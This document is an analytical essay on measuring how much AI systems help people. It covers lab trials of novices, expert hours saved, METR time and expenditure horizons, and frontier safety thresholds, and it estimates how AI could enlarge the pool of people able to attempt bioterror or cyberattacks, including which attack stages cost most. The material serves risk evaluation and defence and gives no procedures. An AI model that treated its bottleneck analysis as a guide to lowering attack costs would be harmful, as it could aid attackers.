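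Cell culture provides the best evidence that AI reduced failures. People with AI were more likely to succeed, needed fewer attempts, and finished about six days sooner (interval 1 to 11 days). The six-day figure compares restricted means, which include people who never finished. We would expect all three results if AI raised the chance of success per attempt. But people worked on several tasks at once, so some of the six days may come from differences in which tasks they did first.

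The medians for the last three tasks cover only the attempts needed to succeed, so they leave out the large majority who never did. AI may therefore have had an effect on these tasks even though the medians are equal. The numbers for the clubs with three attempts show how completely this omission can hide an effect.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four. A group that started well would therefore be ahead at most of the later steps too.

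The trial also suggests that the chance of success varies considerably between people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at these two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have succeeded at both, but four did with AI and five without. People who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.

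In the AI group, people who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more images were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in its internal studies. However, the trial's estimate for text is too imprecise to rule out a link, and people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of using AI more.

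### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The results may have been weak because novices lacked hands-on skill, which text cannot easily teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with the study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on written biology tasks, and concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It adds that the physical barriers would largely disappear for a novice who had AI write the protocol and trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. If so, the trial is reassuring only about people who have to do the laboratory work themselves.

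The other explanation is bad advice. This explanation comes from a November 2026 reanalysis of the cloning task by Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Of the 31 people with AI whose last attempt rested on an unworkable plan, 27 had used the wrong pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, and four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. People could choose both the pieces and the method entirely at a computer.

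The original paper also reports that the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoided several of the old mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because beginners often don't know what information to include. The researchers think trials with newer models could find more uplift. A laboratory trial would still have to confirm this, because better advice helps novices only if they follow it and can do the work.

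The two explanations are compatible, and the cloning task supports both. If a newer model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and they had finished as often as the 29 who had one (41%), about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, and the other 35 would still have failed at the bench. The true gain would probably be smaller, because 41% is an upper bound.

Counting all 31 unworkable plans as harm done by AI would be wrong, because people using only the internet also make mistakes. Twelve of the 77 people with AI finished the cloning task, compared with 14 of the 76 without it, so the advice may have done slight harm, no harm or some good. Researchers could count the unworkable plans in the notebooks of the group without AI in the same way. If fewer than half of that group's plans were unworkable, the models probably misled people. If the share was about the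 same as in the AI group, the models mostly failed to correct mistakes that people would have made anyway.

The hands-on barrier may also be lower than the trial suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak separate basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. The cell culture results give some support to the first estimate, because more than half of the novices without AI succeeded within eight weeks with no teacher.

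However, much of Jia and colleagues' evidence concerns students, who usually have teachers. For example, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022. The low success rates in virus production suggest that some hands-on work takes much longer to learn alone. SecureBio published both this article and the reanalysis, and Mak is an author of both, so they are not independent support for the same view.

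If the slow part is learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures, an AI system might help most after an attempt has gone wrong. The trial was probably a weak test of this, since 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image of their work. METR warns that trials like this measure the user's skill in getting help from the model as well as the model's ability, so they may understate what practised users could achieve. It also says that trials might overstate the real-world effect, and that nobody yet knows which error is larger.

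Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether better advice helps, and adding a third group could help explain the result. Researchers could give this group internet access and a correct plan written by specialists. If the group succeeded no more often than people with AI, hands-on skill would be the main remaining barrier. A much higher success rate would mean that the quality of the AI system's advice was still limiting people's success.

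## Expert hours and money saved

A correct plan is expensive because specialists have to write or check it. An AI system that does part of this work saves the astronomy club some of the specialists' hours and fees. These savings can be much larger than the saving in weeks.

### Counting expert hours

An expert hour replaced is an hour of a specialist's time that someone would otherwise have needed to get the same result. As with Cadillac tasks, work that people would not have done without AI doesn't count. Suppose the club's system compares twelve lens designs, which would take an optician 40 hours. If the club would otherwise have paid the optician for 5 hours to recommend an equally good design, the system has replaced 5 expert hours, not 40.

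Suppose that specialists charge $100 an hour and each building attempt uses $2,000 of materials. Without the AI system, the club needs 60 hours of specialist help with planning, plus 10 hours after each failure to find out what went wrong. It expects four failures, so it needs 100 hours in all. With the system, it needs 15 hours for planning and expects three failures, so it needs 45 hours in all. The system costs $200.

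| | Without the AI system | With the AI system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 100 | 45 | 55% |
| Specialists' fees | $10,000 | $4,500 | 55% |
| Materials | $10,000 | $8,000 | 20% |
| AI system | | $200 | |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $12,700 | 37% |
| Expected duration | 34 weeks | 26 weeks | 24% |

The AI system therefore saves 55% of the expert hours, 37% of the money and 24% of the weeks. The saving in money depends on what specialists charge. If a retired optician helps for free, the club saves 18%, and if specialists charge $300 an hour, it saves 46%. Expert hours don't change with the fee, so they are easier to compare between projects.

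Researchers could measure expert hours by letting volunteers, some with AI and some without, consult a specialist, and recording how much time each volunteer uses. People ask for more help when it is free, so the researchers could give each volunteer a budget to pay for the specialist's time and let them keep what they don't spend.

Estimating the hours from finished work takes less effort but tends to miss time spent on dead ends. METR (2026) found this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR asked two contributors how long six of their improvements had taken, and had an AI model estimate the times from the code and its records. The model's total was about 37% too low. It estimated 7 hours for one small change that had taken 40. Both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which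 the finished code doesn't show.

### Trying the AI system first

People often don't know in advance whether an AI system will get a task right. They can try it, check the answer, and do the work themselves if the answer is bad. The expected time is then

E = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the AI system takes, R is the time it takes to review the answer, w is the chance that the answer is good enough, and H is the time the person needs to do the task. Trying the system first saves time if E is less than H, which means that w must be greater than (M + R)/H.

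Suppose the system answers almost at once, the review takes 1 hour and the task takes a person 10 hours. Trying the system first saves time on average if it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. If it succeeds in half of them, the expected time is 6 hours. If it succeeds in only 5%, the expected time is 10.5 hours, and the person would do better to work without the system.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to office work. This OpenAI test uses tasks that experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Other professionals compared unlabeled results from each model and a human expert. On 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and reviewers took 109 to review a result, so a model has to win about 27% of the comparisons to save time.

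| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed-up, ignoring review | Speed-up, trying once | Speed-up, trying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as the experts, but using it made them only 1.12 times as fast after counting the time spent reviewing and redoing its work. GPT-4o would have slowed the experts down because its work too rarely beat theirs.

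If every try has the same chance of success, an extra try is worthwhile whenever the first one is, so trying repeatedly increases GPT-5's saving and GPT-4o's loss. Patwardhan and colleagues think this assumption makes the models look less useful than they are, because people improve their instructions after a bad answer and get faster at reviewing. But it could also make them look more useful than they are. If a model always succeeds at 39% of tasks and never at the rest, a second try wastes time.

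All four models are old, and newer ones may well save more, but the time experts spend checking results still limits the saving. Even with a model that never fails, an expert who spends 109 minutes checking each result can be at most 3.7 times as fast as one who works unaided. Saving more would require checking faster or not checking at all.

The share of comparisons won is also a strict measure of success, because a result can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When other professionals rated GPT-5's losing results, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If we count only those as failures, GPT-5's chance of success rises to roughly 82%, and trying it once makes the expert about 2.2 times as fast. People who need a usable result rather than a polished one may therefore save much more time than the published figures suggest.

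### When the user cannot judge the answer

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad answer, which a beginner often can't do. Suppose the reviewer catches a bad answer with probability d, and a bad answer that gets through wastes F hours before the person does the task properly. The expected time is then

E = M + R + (1 − w)(H + (1 − d)F)

In the ten-hour example, suppose each missed mistake leads the club to waste 40 hours on building.

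| Bad answers caught | Expected time if the AI system succeeds half the time | Success rate needed to save time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 hours | 10% |
| Half | 16 hours | 70% |
| None | 26 hours | 82% |

Without the AI system, the task takes 10 hours. A system that saves an expert 4 hours would therefore cost a beginner 16.

This comparison understates how much the AI system helps, because beginners also make mistakes in their own work. The more mistakes they make, the less reliable the system has to be to save them time. Suppose the member's own answer is wrong 40% of the time, and each mistake again wastes 40 hours. Working alone then takes an expected 26 hours. A member who can't spot mistakes has no reason to spend an hour on the review, and without it the system saves time if it succeeds more than about 61% of the time.

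Rare but serious mistakes can cancel the saving even for people who catch most errors. The professionals rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results, or about 2% of all its results, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Trying GPT-5 once saves an average of 44 minutes per task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic result, an extra loss of about 40 hours from each one would cancel that saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

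Beginners can also pay a specialist to do the review. If the AI system succeeds half the time and the specialist does the task whenever it fails, the club still needs the specialist, but for an average of 6 hours instead of 10. If a quick test can show whether the answer is right, such as checking a camera's size against a drawing, the club may not need a specialist at all. An AI system can therefore replace more expert hours in work where mistakes quickly become obvious.

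### Hours of work an AI can do alone

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete by itself half the time. Length is how long the task takes human professionals, so the horizon is also in hours, but it doesn't measure hours saved. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019 on software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours.

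A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at ten-hour tasks half the time. If reviewing its answer takes an hour, trying the model first saves an average of 4 hours per task. If the club's 60 hours of specialist planning consist of six such tasks, the expected saving is 24 hours.

A model with a one-hour time horizon, a tenth as long, could save just as much time, because the member splits up the project and fits the answers together. Suppose the member can split the same work into 60 one-hour questions and check each answer in 6 minutes. If the model gets half of them right, the member saves 0.4 hours per question on average, or 24 hours in all.

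Time horizons are suited to measuring what an AI system could do without people. They can underestimate planning uplift, as in this example, or overestimate it if the model is good at software but the project depends on something else.

### Comparing what people and AI agents cost

The time horizon also doesn't fix how much an AI agent may spend on a task. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a human would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

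Another METR (2026) note from the same month describes each agent or human with a curve of score against spending. Researchers can read the curve in either direction, as they can the club's graph of grades against hours. The score alone is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but the measure has to take spending into account if the score changes a lot.

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% cut in training time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on the record from March 2026. The money covered both the model and the computers it used for experiments.

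When METR checked the results, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the project, so METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to its progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test several newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.

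The horizon is sensitive to the estimate of human cost, which relies heavily on two interviews:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is more than METR allowed any agent to spend, so it is presumably an extrapolation.

METR also counted computing costs for the agents but not for people. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have been cheaper. The two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, for 25 records between them, so leaving out people's computing costs makes less difference.

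At an expenditure horizon of $3,300, the agent and people cost the same for the same improvement, so the agent saves nothing. The saving is largest at a smaller budget. Suppose an agent reaches a 1% improvement for $500, 1.2% for $1,500 and 1.32% for $3,300, while human work costs $2,500 per 1%. At 1%, the agent saves $2,000. The next 0.2% costs $1,000 with the agent but $500 with people, so a sensible buyer would switch to people at that point. METR calls this largest gap the "cost saving" and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

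Neither figure measures uplift, because METR compared agents working alone with people working alone. Measuring uplift would require a third curve, for people working with an agent. That curve should be higher than the other two if people use the agent well, but developers in METR's first timing trial were slower with AI. METR says an experiment to measure the curve would be very informative but hard to organise.

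### Experts whom an actor cannot safely ask

All these estimates use the normal market rate for an expert's time. Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages for each occupation, which they note probably understate the cost of such experienced people. The market rate could be much further from the true cost for someone planning something harmful, because an expert might refuse to help, or might report the plan to the police.

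To illustrate the effect with a harmless secret, suppose the club enters its spectrograph for a $50,000 prize that it will certainly win unless a rival hears of the design. Each specialist it consults has a 5% chance of telling the rival. Without the AI system, the club consults five specialists, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the expected loss is $11,300. With the system, it consults two, and the expected loss is $4,900. Including these losses, the project costs $31,300 without the system and $17,600 with it. The saving rises from 37% to 44%, although the calculation uses the same expert hours as before.

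The risk of a leak depends on how many people know the secret, and hardly at all on how long they work. If an AI system replaced 90 of the 100 expert hours but the club still needed one specialist, the chance of a leak would still be 5%. Replacing the last few hours could therefore be worth much more to a malicious actor than those hours would cost. If no expert will help at any price, there is no clear figure for the money saved, and it is better to report which kinds of expert the project no longer needs.

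This argument is weaker for groups that already have their own experts. It also assumes that asking an AI system is safer than asking a person, but a company that monitors how people use its models may notice a harmful project.

### A price index for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind has tried to assess the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks by the resources they require. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main risk is a sharp fall in those requirements. Some stages of an attack have traditionally taken so much time, skill or money that only well-resourced groups could manage them. If AI makes those stages much easier, such attacks could become more common even if AI introduces no new kind of attack.

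They propose to track this the way economists track inflation. A consumer price index follows the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and their index would follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks. They chose seven types of attack after analysing more than 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and they would update the basket as attacks change.

An average over a basket of projects can hide a steep fall in the cost of one project. If a basket contains ten attack projects that each cost $20,000, and AI cuts the cost of one to $2,000, the whole basket becomes only 9% cheaper. An attacker can choose whichever attack has become cheap, so evaluators should publish the cost of each type of attack as well as the average.

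For each expensive stage, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues suggest four measures of how far AI reduces the cost:

- how long the AI takes, compared with people or tools without AI
- how often it succeeds
- how much expertise the user still needs, which evaluators might infer from how complex the instructions have to be
- how easily it can repeat the task against many targets.

The last measure doesn't apply to the club's project, because the club wants only one spectrograph. It matters for cyberattacks because an attacker can reuse the same work against many victims.

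To find the expensive stages, the team asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI. The experts gave ranges for the days of work and other expenses at each stage, assuming a Google security specialist of median skill did the work. One or two experts estimated each case, and the experts then commented on one another's figures. The team converted days into money using a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

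| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Pursuing the final aim | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the tools remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the tools | 2 | 3% |

The shares are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because a different salary would change the cost of every stage by a similar proportion. A single case could also distort the dollar amounts, since excluding the 2020 SolarWinds attack lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

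The team planned to combine the four measures into a "cost differential score" for each model, but the paper gives no formula or score. It instead reports how often a model succeeded on its own. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges. The paper also uses such tests to chart where AI might reduce costs. These results don't show how much time or money an attacker would save, because nobody tested people with and without the model.

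### A tenfold reduction in cost

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), a set of rules for managing severe risks from the company's models, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reached the threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks if it led to "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", meaning a reduction to a tenth of the previous cost or less. A separate threshold covered models that could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating the attacks.

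A tenfold reduction in cost is hard to reach because an AI system has to make almost every expensive part of a project cheaper. The club's costs fall by a factor of only 1.6. A tenfold reduction would bring the total down to $2,000, which covers only the materials for one attempt, so the club would have to succeed the first time, with free AI and no specialists. Expert hours would fall tenfold much sooner, once the club needed only 10 of them, so an evaluator would have to decide which resources count.

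The Google experts' estimates suggest that cyberattacks are similar. If AI made preparing the tools free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. AI would have to make the five most expensive stages free to cut the cost tenfold. These are averages, though, and an attack with almost all its cost in one stage could become ten times cheaper much more easily.

Google DeepMind dropped the tenfold figure in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). A model now reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.0 also removed the separate threshold for cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the wording of the cyber threshold but recommends stronger security for models that reach it. Neither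 version's cyber threshold uses a cost differential score.

The new wording is closer to what matters, because the same reduction in cost can cause different amounts of harm. A tenfold reduction may change little if hardly anyone wants to carry out the attack, while a threefold reduction could do great damage if many people can almost afford it. But the new threshold contains no number that outsiders can check against a cost estimate, as they could with a tenfold reduction. To apply it, Google DeepMind has to estimate how many more attacks people would attempt, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

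## How many more people could attempt the project

The AI system cuts the cost of the astronomy club's spectrograph from $20,000 to $12,700. A club with $20,000 saves money, while a club with $15,000 can now afford to start the project. To count such newcomers, researchers have to work out what a project requires and how many people meet those requirements.

### The pool of capable actors

Most projects require a minimum level of skill, money, free time and contacts, such as a supplier who will sell the parts. The pool of capable actors is everyone who meets all of these minimums, whether or not they want to do the project.

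Suppose a country has 100,000 amateur astronomers whose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within one standard deviation of the mean. Building a spectrograph requires skill at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so 621 of them (0.62%) are skilled enough. If AI lowers the requirement to 2.0 standard deviations, 2,275 people (2.28%) qualify, or 3.7 times as many.

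The same reduction makes less difference, in proportion, to a project that more people can already do:

| Skill required, before and after | People who qualify before | People who qualify after | Ratio | People added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 3.0 | 23 | 135 | 5.8 | 112 |
| 2.5 to 2.0 | 621 | 2,275 | 3.7 | 1,654 |
| 1.5 to 1.0 | 6,681 | 15,866 | 2.4 | 9,185 |
| 0.5 to 0 | 30,854 | 50,000 | 1.6 | 19,146 |

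The easiest project gains the most people who could attempt it, but the hardest has the largest proportional increase. The bell curve thins out so quickly far from the mean that the people just below a high requirement outnumber everyone above it.

These ratios depend on the shape of the curve in its tail, where there are few people to measure. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal but has a thicker tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, it puts 1.06% of people above 2.5 and 2.59% above 2.0, so lowering the requirement from 2.5 to 2.0 multiplies the pool by 2.4 instead of 3.7. In the top row of the table, the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 5.8. There may also be gaps between skill levels. If a two-year course takes people from 1 standard deviation to 3, and nobody is in between, lowering the requirement from 2.5 to 2.0 adds no one.

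Trials can't easily measure how many more people could do a project with AI. Suppose 0.62% of people can do it unaided and 2.28% can do it with AI. A trial with 77 people in each group would then average about half a success without AI and fewer than two with it. There is a 17% chance that nobody in the AI group would succeed, even though AI had almost quadrupled the number of people capable of it.

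### Requirements that still exclude newcomers

A lower skill requirement helps only people who meet all the other requirements. Suppose building a spectrograph also requires a workshop, and 10% of the astronomers have one. If workshops are equally common at every skill level, the number of people who could attempt the project grows from 62 to 228, still a factor of 3.7.

But skilled builders are more likely to own a workshop. If half of the original 621 have one and only 5% of the 1,654 newcomers do, the pool grows from about 310 people to about 390, an increase of 27%. If none of the newcomers has a workshop, the pool doesn't grow at all. Some requirements also limit how many people can act at once. If suppliers make only 200 suitable gratings a year, at most 200 people can build a spectrograph that year, however large the pool is.

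Lowering the cost and the skill requirement together can have a much larger effect than lowering either alone. Suppose the share of people who can spare at least x dollars is proportional to x^−1.5. Cutting the cost from $20,000 to $12,700 then doubles the number who can afford the project. If money and skill are independent, combining this with the 3.7-fold increase from the lower skill requirement makes the pool about seven times as large.

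### Capability and intent

People in the pool could do the project, but perhaps few of them want to. Here, an "attempt" means one person's or group's whole project, not a single try at building.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) claims that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to cause one. If AI gave those skills to a hundred times as many people, the risk would be a hundred times as high. This is true only if the newcomers are as likely to try and to succeed as the people who already had the skills.

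Suppose 5% of the 621 astronomers who can build a spectrograph unaided start one each year, or 31 attempts. The pool has grown 3.7-fold, but if 1% of the newcomers start one each year, the total rises to only 48, or 1.5 times as many. If 10% do, because they had wanted a spectrograph for years, the total rises to 196, or 6.3 times as many.

Few people who could carry out a biological attack seem to want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* draws on a database that contained only 107 bioterrorist incidents when it was last updated in 2017.

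This evidence mostly concerns people already in the pool, most of whom trained for years for other reasons. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the worry that, although few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, AI could give the skills to people who already have the intent. Attempts could then grow faster than the pool, because the newcomers would include people whom only a lack of skill had held back. But people who want to do harm often have simpler methods available and may keep using them.

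*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates attempts and successes separately. It rates an increase in both as "likely or probable" when AI helps with planning. When AI capabilities spread to new actors, it rates an increase in successes as highly likely but an increase in attempts as unlikely. These ratings are expert judgements and don't estimate how many more attempts to expect.

### Multiplying capable people by the share who would try

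*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives such numbers for one scenario, in which one to five people try to start an epidemic. Righetti divides the world's population by education and estimates how many people in each group pass each filter. His 90% ranges are in brackets.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | People with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Other people |
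|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Capable people who would try each year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
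| With AI: share who could do the laboratory work | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| With AI: capable people who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Righetti first assumes that about 20% of novices in general would overcome the practical obstacles, which include setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. He then raises this rate because people who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable or determined than average. His text raises it to 50%, but his detailed table uses 26%. Multiplying the success rates of two unrelated groups would have underestimated the size of the pool.

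The AI figures describe a hypothetical system. They assume a trial has found that AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science degree complete the laboratory work within three months. They also assume attack plans written with AI score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. The eight-week trial with mid-2025 models found no such gain in laboratory work.

In Righetti's simulations, an estimated 89,000 people (23,000 to 405,000) could attempt the project today, and 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) could with the AI system, eleven times as many. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

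Multiplying the central figures in the table gives about 98,000 capable people today and 1.13 million with AI. The expected number of attempts by capable people rises about sevenfold, from 0.8 to 5.6 per century. The number of capable people grows faster than the number of attempts because most newcomers come from groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

Even the sevenfold rise depends on Righetti's assumption that AI makes people outside the PhD group twice as willing to try. If their willingness stayed the same, attempts would rise only 4.4-fold. He reasons that someone who expects a project to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

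His estimates of willingness are the weakest inputs. One, based on a search for past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic if they had been able to, is 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Another, based on a comparison with the 32 publicly listed plots against US presidents since the Second World War, is about 0.1. Some experts he surveyed gave answers as high as 100. Public records also miss attempts that police stopped quietly or people abandoned, and government agencies may have better data.

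Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median specialist expected the pool to grow from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewers had already read a draft with Righetti's figures, which may have moved their estimates closer to his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

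### What a test score shows

To estimate what share of people could do the laboratory work with AI, researchers need evidence of what AI enables people to do. The February 2026 study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* concludes that the pool of people with access to rare biological knowledge is growing. Novices with AI scored 28% on its virology test, compared with 22% for experts without AI.

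This doesn't mean that novices with AI could do an expert's job. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. Practising experts scored 22%, so a person can also do the real work without answering most of these questions correctly. On another test, in molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

The virology figures come from a small group. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science did the multiple-choice and written tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding and design tasks.

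An average score also doesn't show how many people meet a requirement. An average of 28% could mean that everyone scored 28%, or that a few people did very well and the rest did badly. If the project requires 50%, nobody qualifies in the first case, but a few people do in the second. Researchers who want to estimate how many people could attempt the project should choose a pass mark in advance and report how many people reach it.

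The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Anyone who can copy the model's answers can match that score. For questions like these, a lack of knowledge would rule out hardly anyone, and the number of people who could attempt the project would depend on manual skill, money, time and contacts. The study tested none of these because all its tasks were digital.

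One task shows how a person can meet a requirement without AI. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based. People without AI scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, which AI might have helped with. A colleague who knew the right paper could also have removed that need.

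The study also found that participants with AI were more confident throughout, and that both groups overestimated themselves. When people said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. People decide whether to start a project based on what they think they can do, so AI could lead more people outside the pool to try, and most of those attempts would fail.

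### Novices or people with partial expertise

Uplift studies have mostly recruited novices, partly because there are so many of them. Righetti estimates that science graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than 100 to 1. Novices also have more room to improve. If 20% of PhDs can already do the laboratory work, AI can increase that number at most fivefold, but the number of science graduates who can do it could rise a hundredfold. This is why Righetti concentrates on non-experts.

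One reason to measure people with partial expertise is that AI may help them first. They know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may lack only one or two things. In the bell curve example, everyone who joins the pool when the requirement falls from 2.5 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean was already far above average. A trial of ordinary astronomers, within 1 standard deviation of the mean, would show that none of them could build a spectrograph with AI and would miss the near-quadrupling of the pool.

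Whether a study tests partial experts, such as biology PhDs, or novices matters more for estimating attempts than for estimating the pool of people who could make them. Righetti's central figures imply that biology PhDs make up only a fifth of the people who could carry out an attack today but would make three-quarters of the attempts. If an early AI system doubled the PhDs' success rate in the laboratory and helped nobody else, the pool would grow by 20% and attempts by 76%, but a trial with novices would find no uplift. In his scenario with a more capable system, PhDs would make only about a fifth of the attempts. Testing partial experts would therefore give an earlier warning, while testing novices would show whether the much larger increase in that scenario had begun.

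Some past cases also involved experts, such as the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which the main suspect was an anthrax researcher. But a handful of cases from before modern AI can't show who would use AI. Novices may be missing from the record because they could not succeed without it.

Different kinds of help may also benefit different people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that experts expect help with scientific reasoning to benefit skilled individuals and groups, and help with the building stage to benefit novices as well. These expectations are hypotheses, not trial results.

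Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found some evidence against the idea that knowledgeable users always get more from AI. They asked AI agents to operate specialised biology software and added biological detail to some of the instructions to imitate more knowledgeable users. The extra detail helped with some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. However, the study had no human participants, and a real expert could also have noticed and corrected the agents' mistakes.

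Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. Comparing each expert's work with and without AI helps. Researchers could also use a short test to recruit people who narrowly fail to do a task unaided. Researchers would learn more from this group than from an equally large sample of beginners about how fast the number of people who could attempt the project is growing.

### Thresholds that name the person helped

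AI companies have to make the same choice when they set safety thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 with creating known threats. The Critical threshold covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that could carry out the whole process of creating a threat without people. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

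Anthropic set similar thresholds in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The lower threshold covered help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one covered help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources and teams of experts.

The novice in these thresholds has some relevant training. The ten people who took the virology test in the February study had less than either company describes, so a weak result from people like them would not show that a model is below the threshold. People with a science degree are a closer match.

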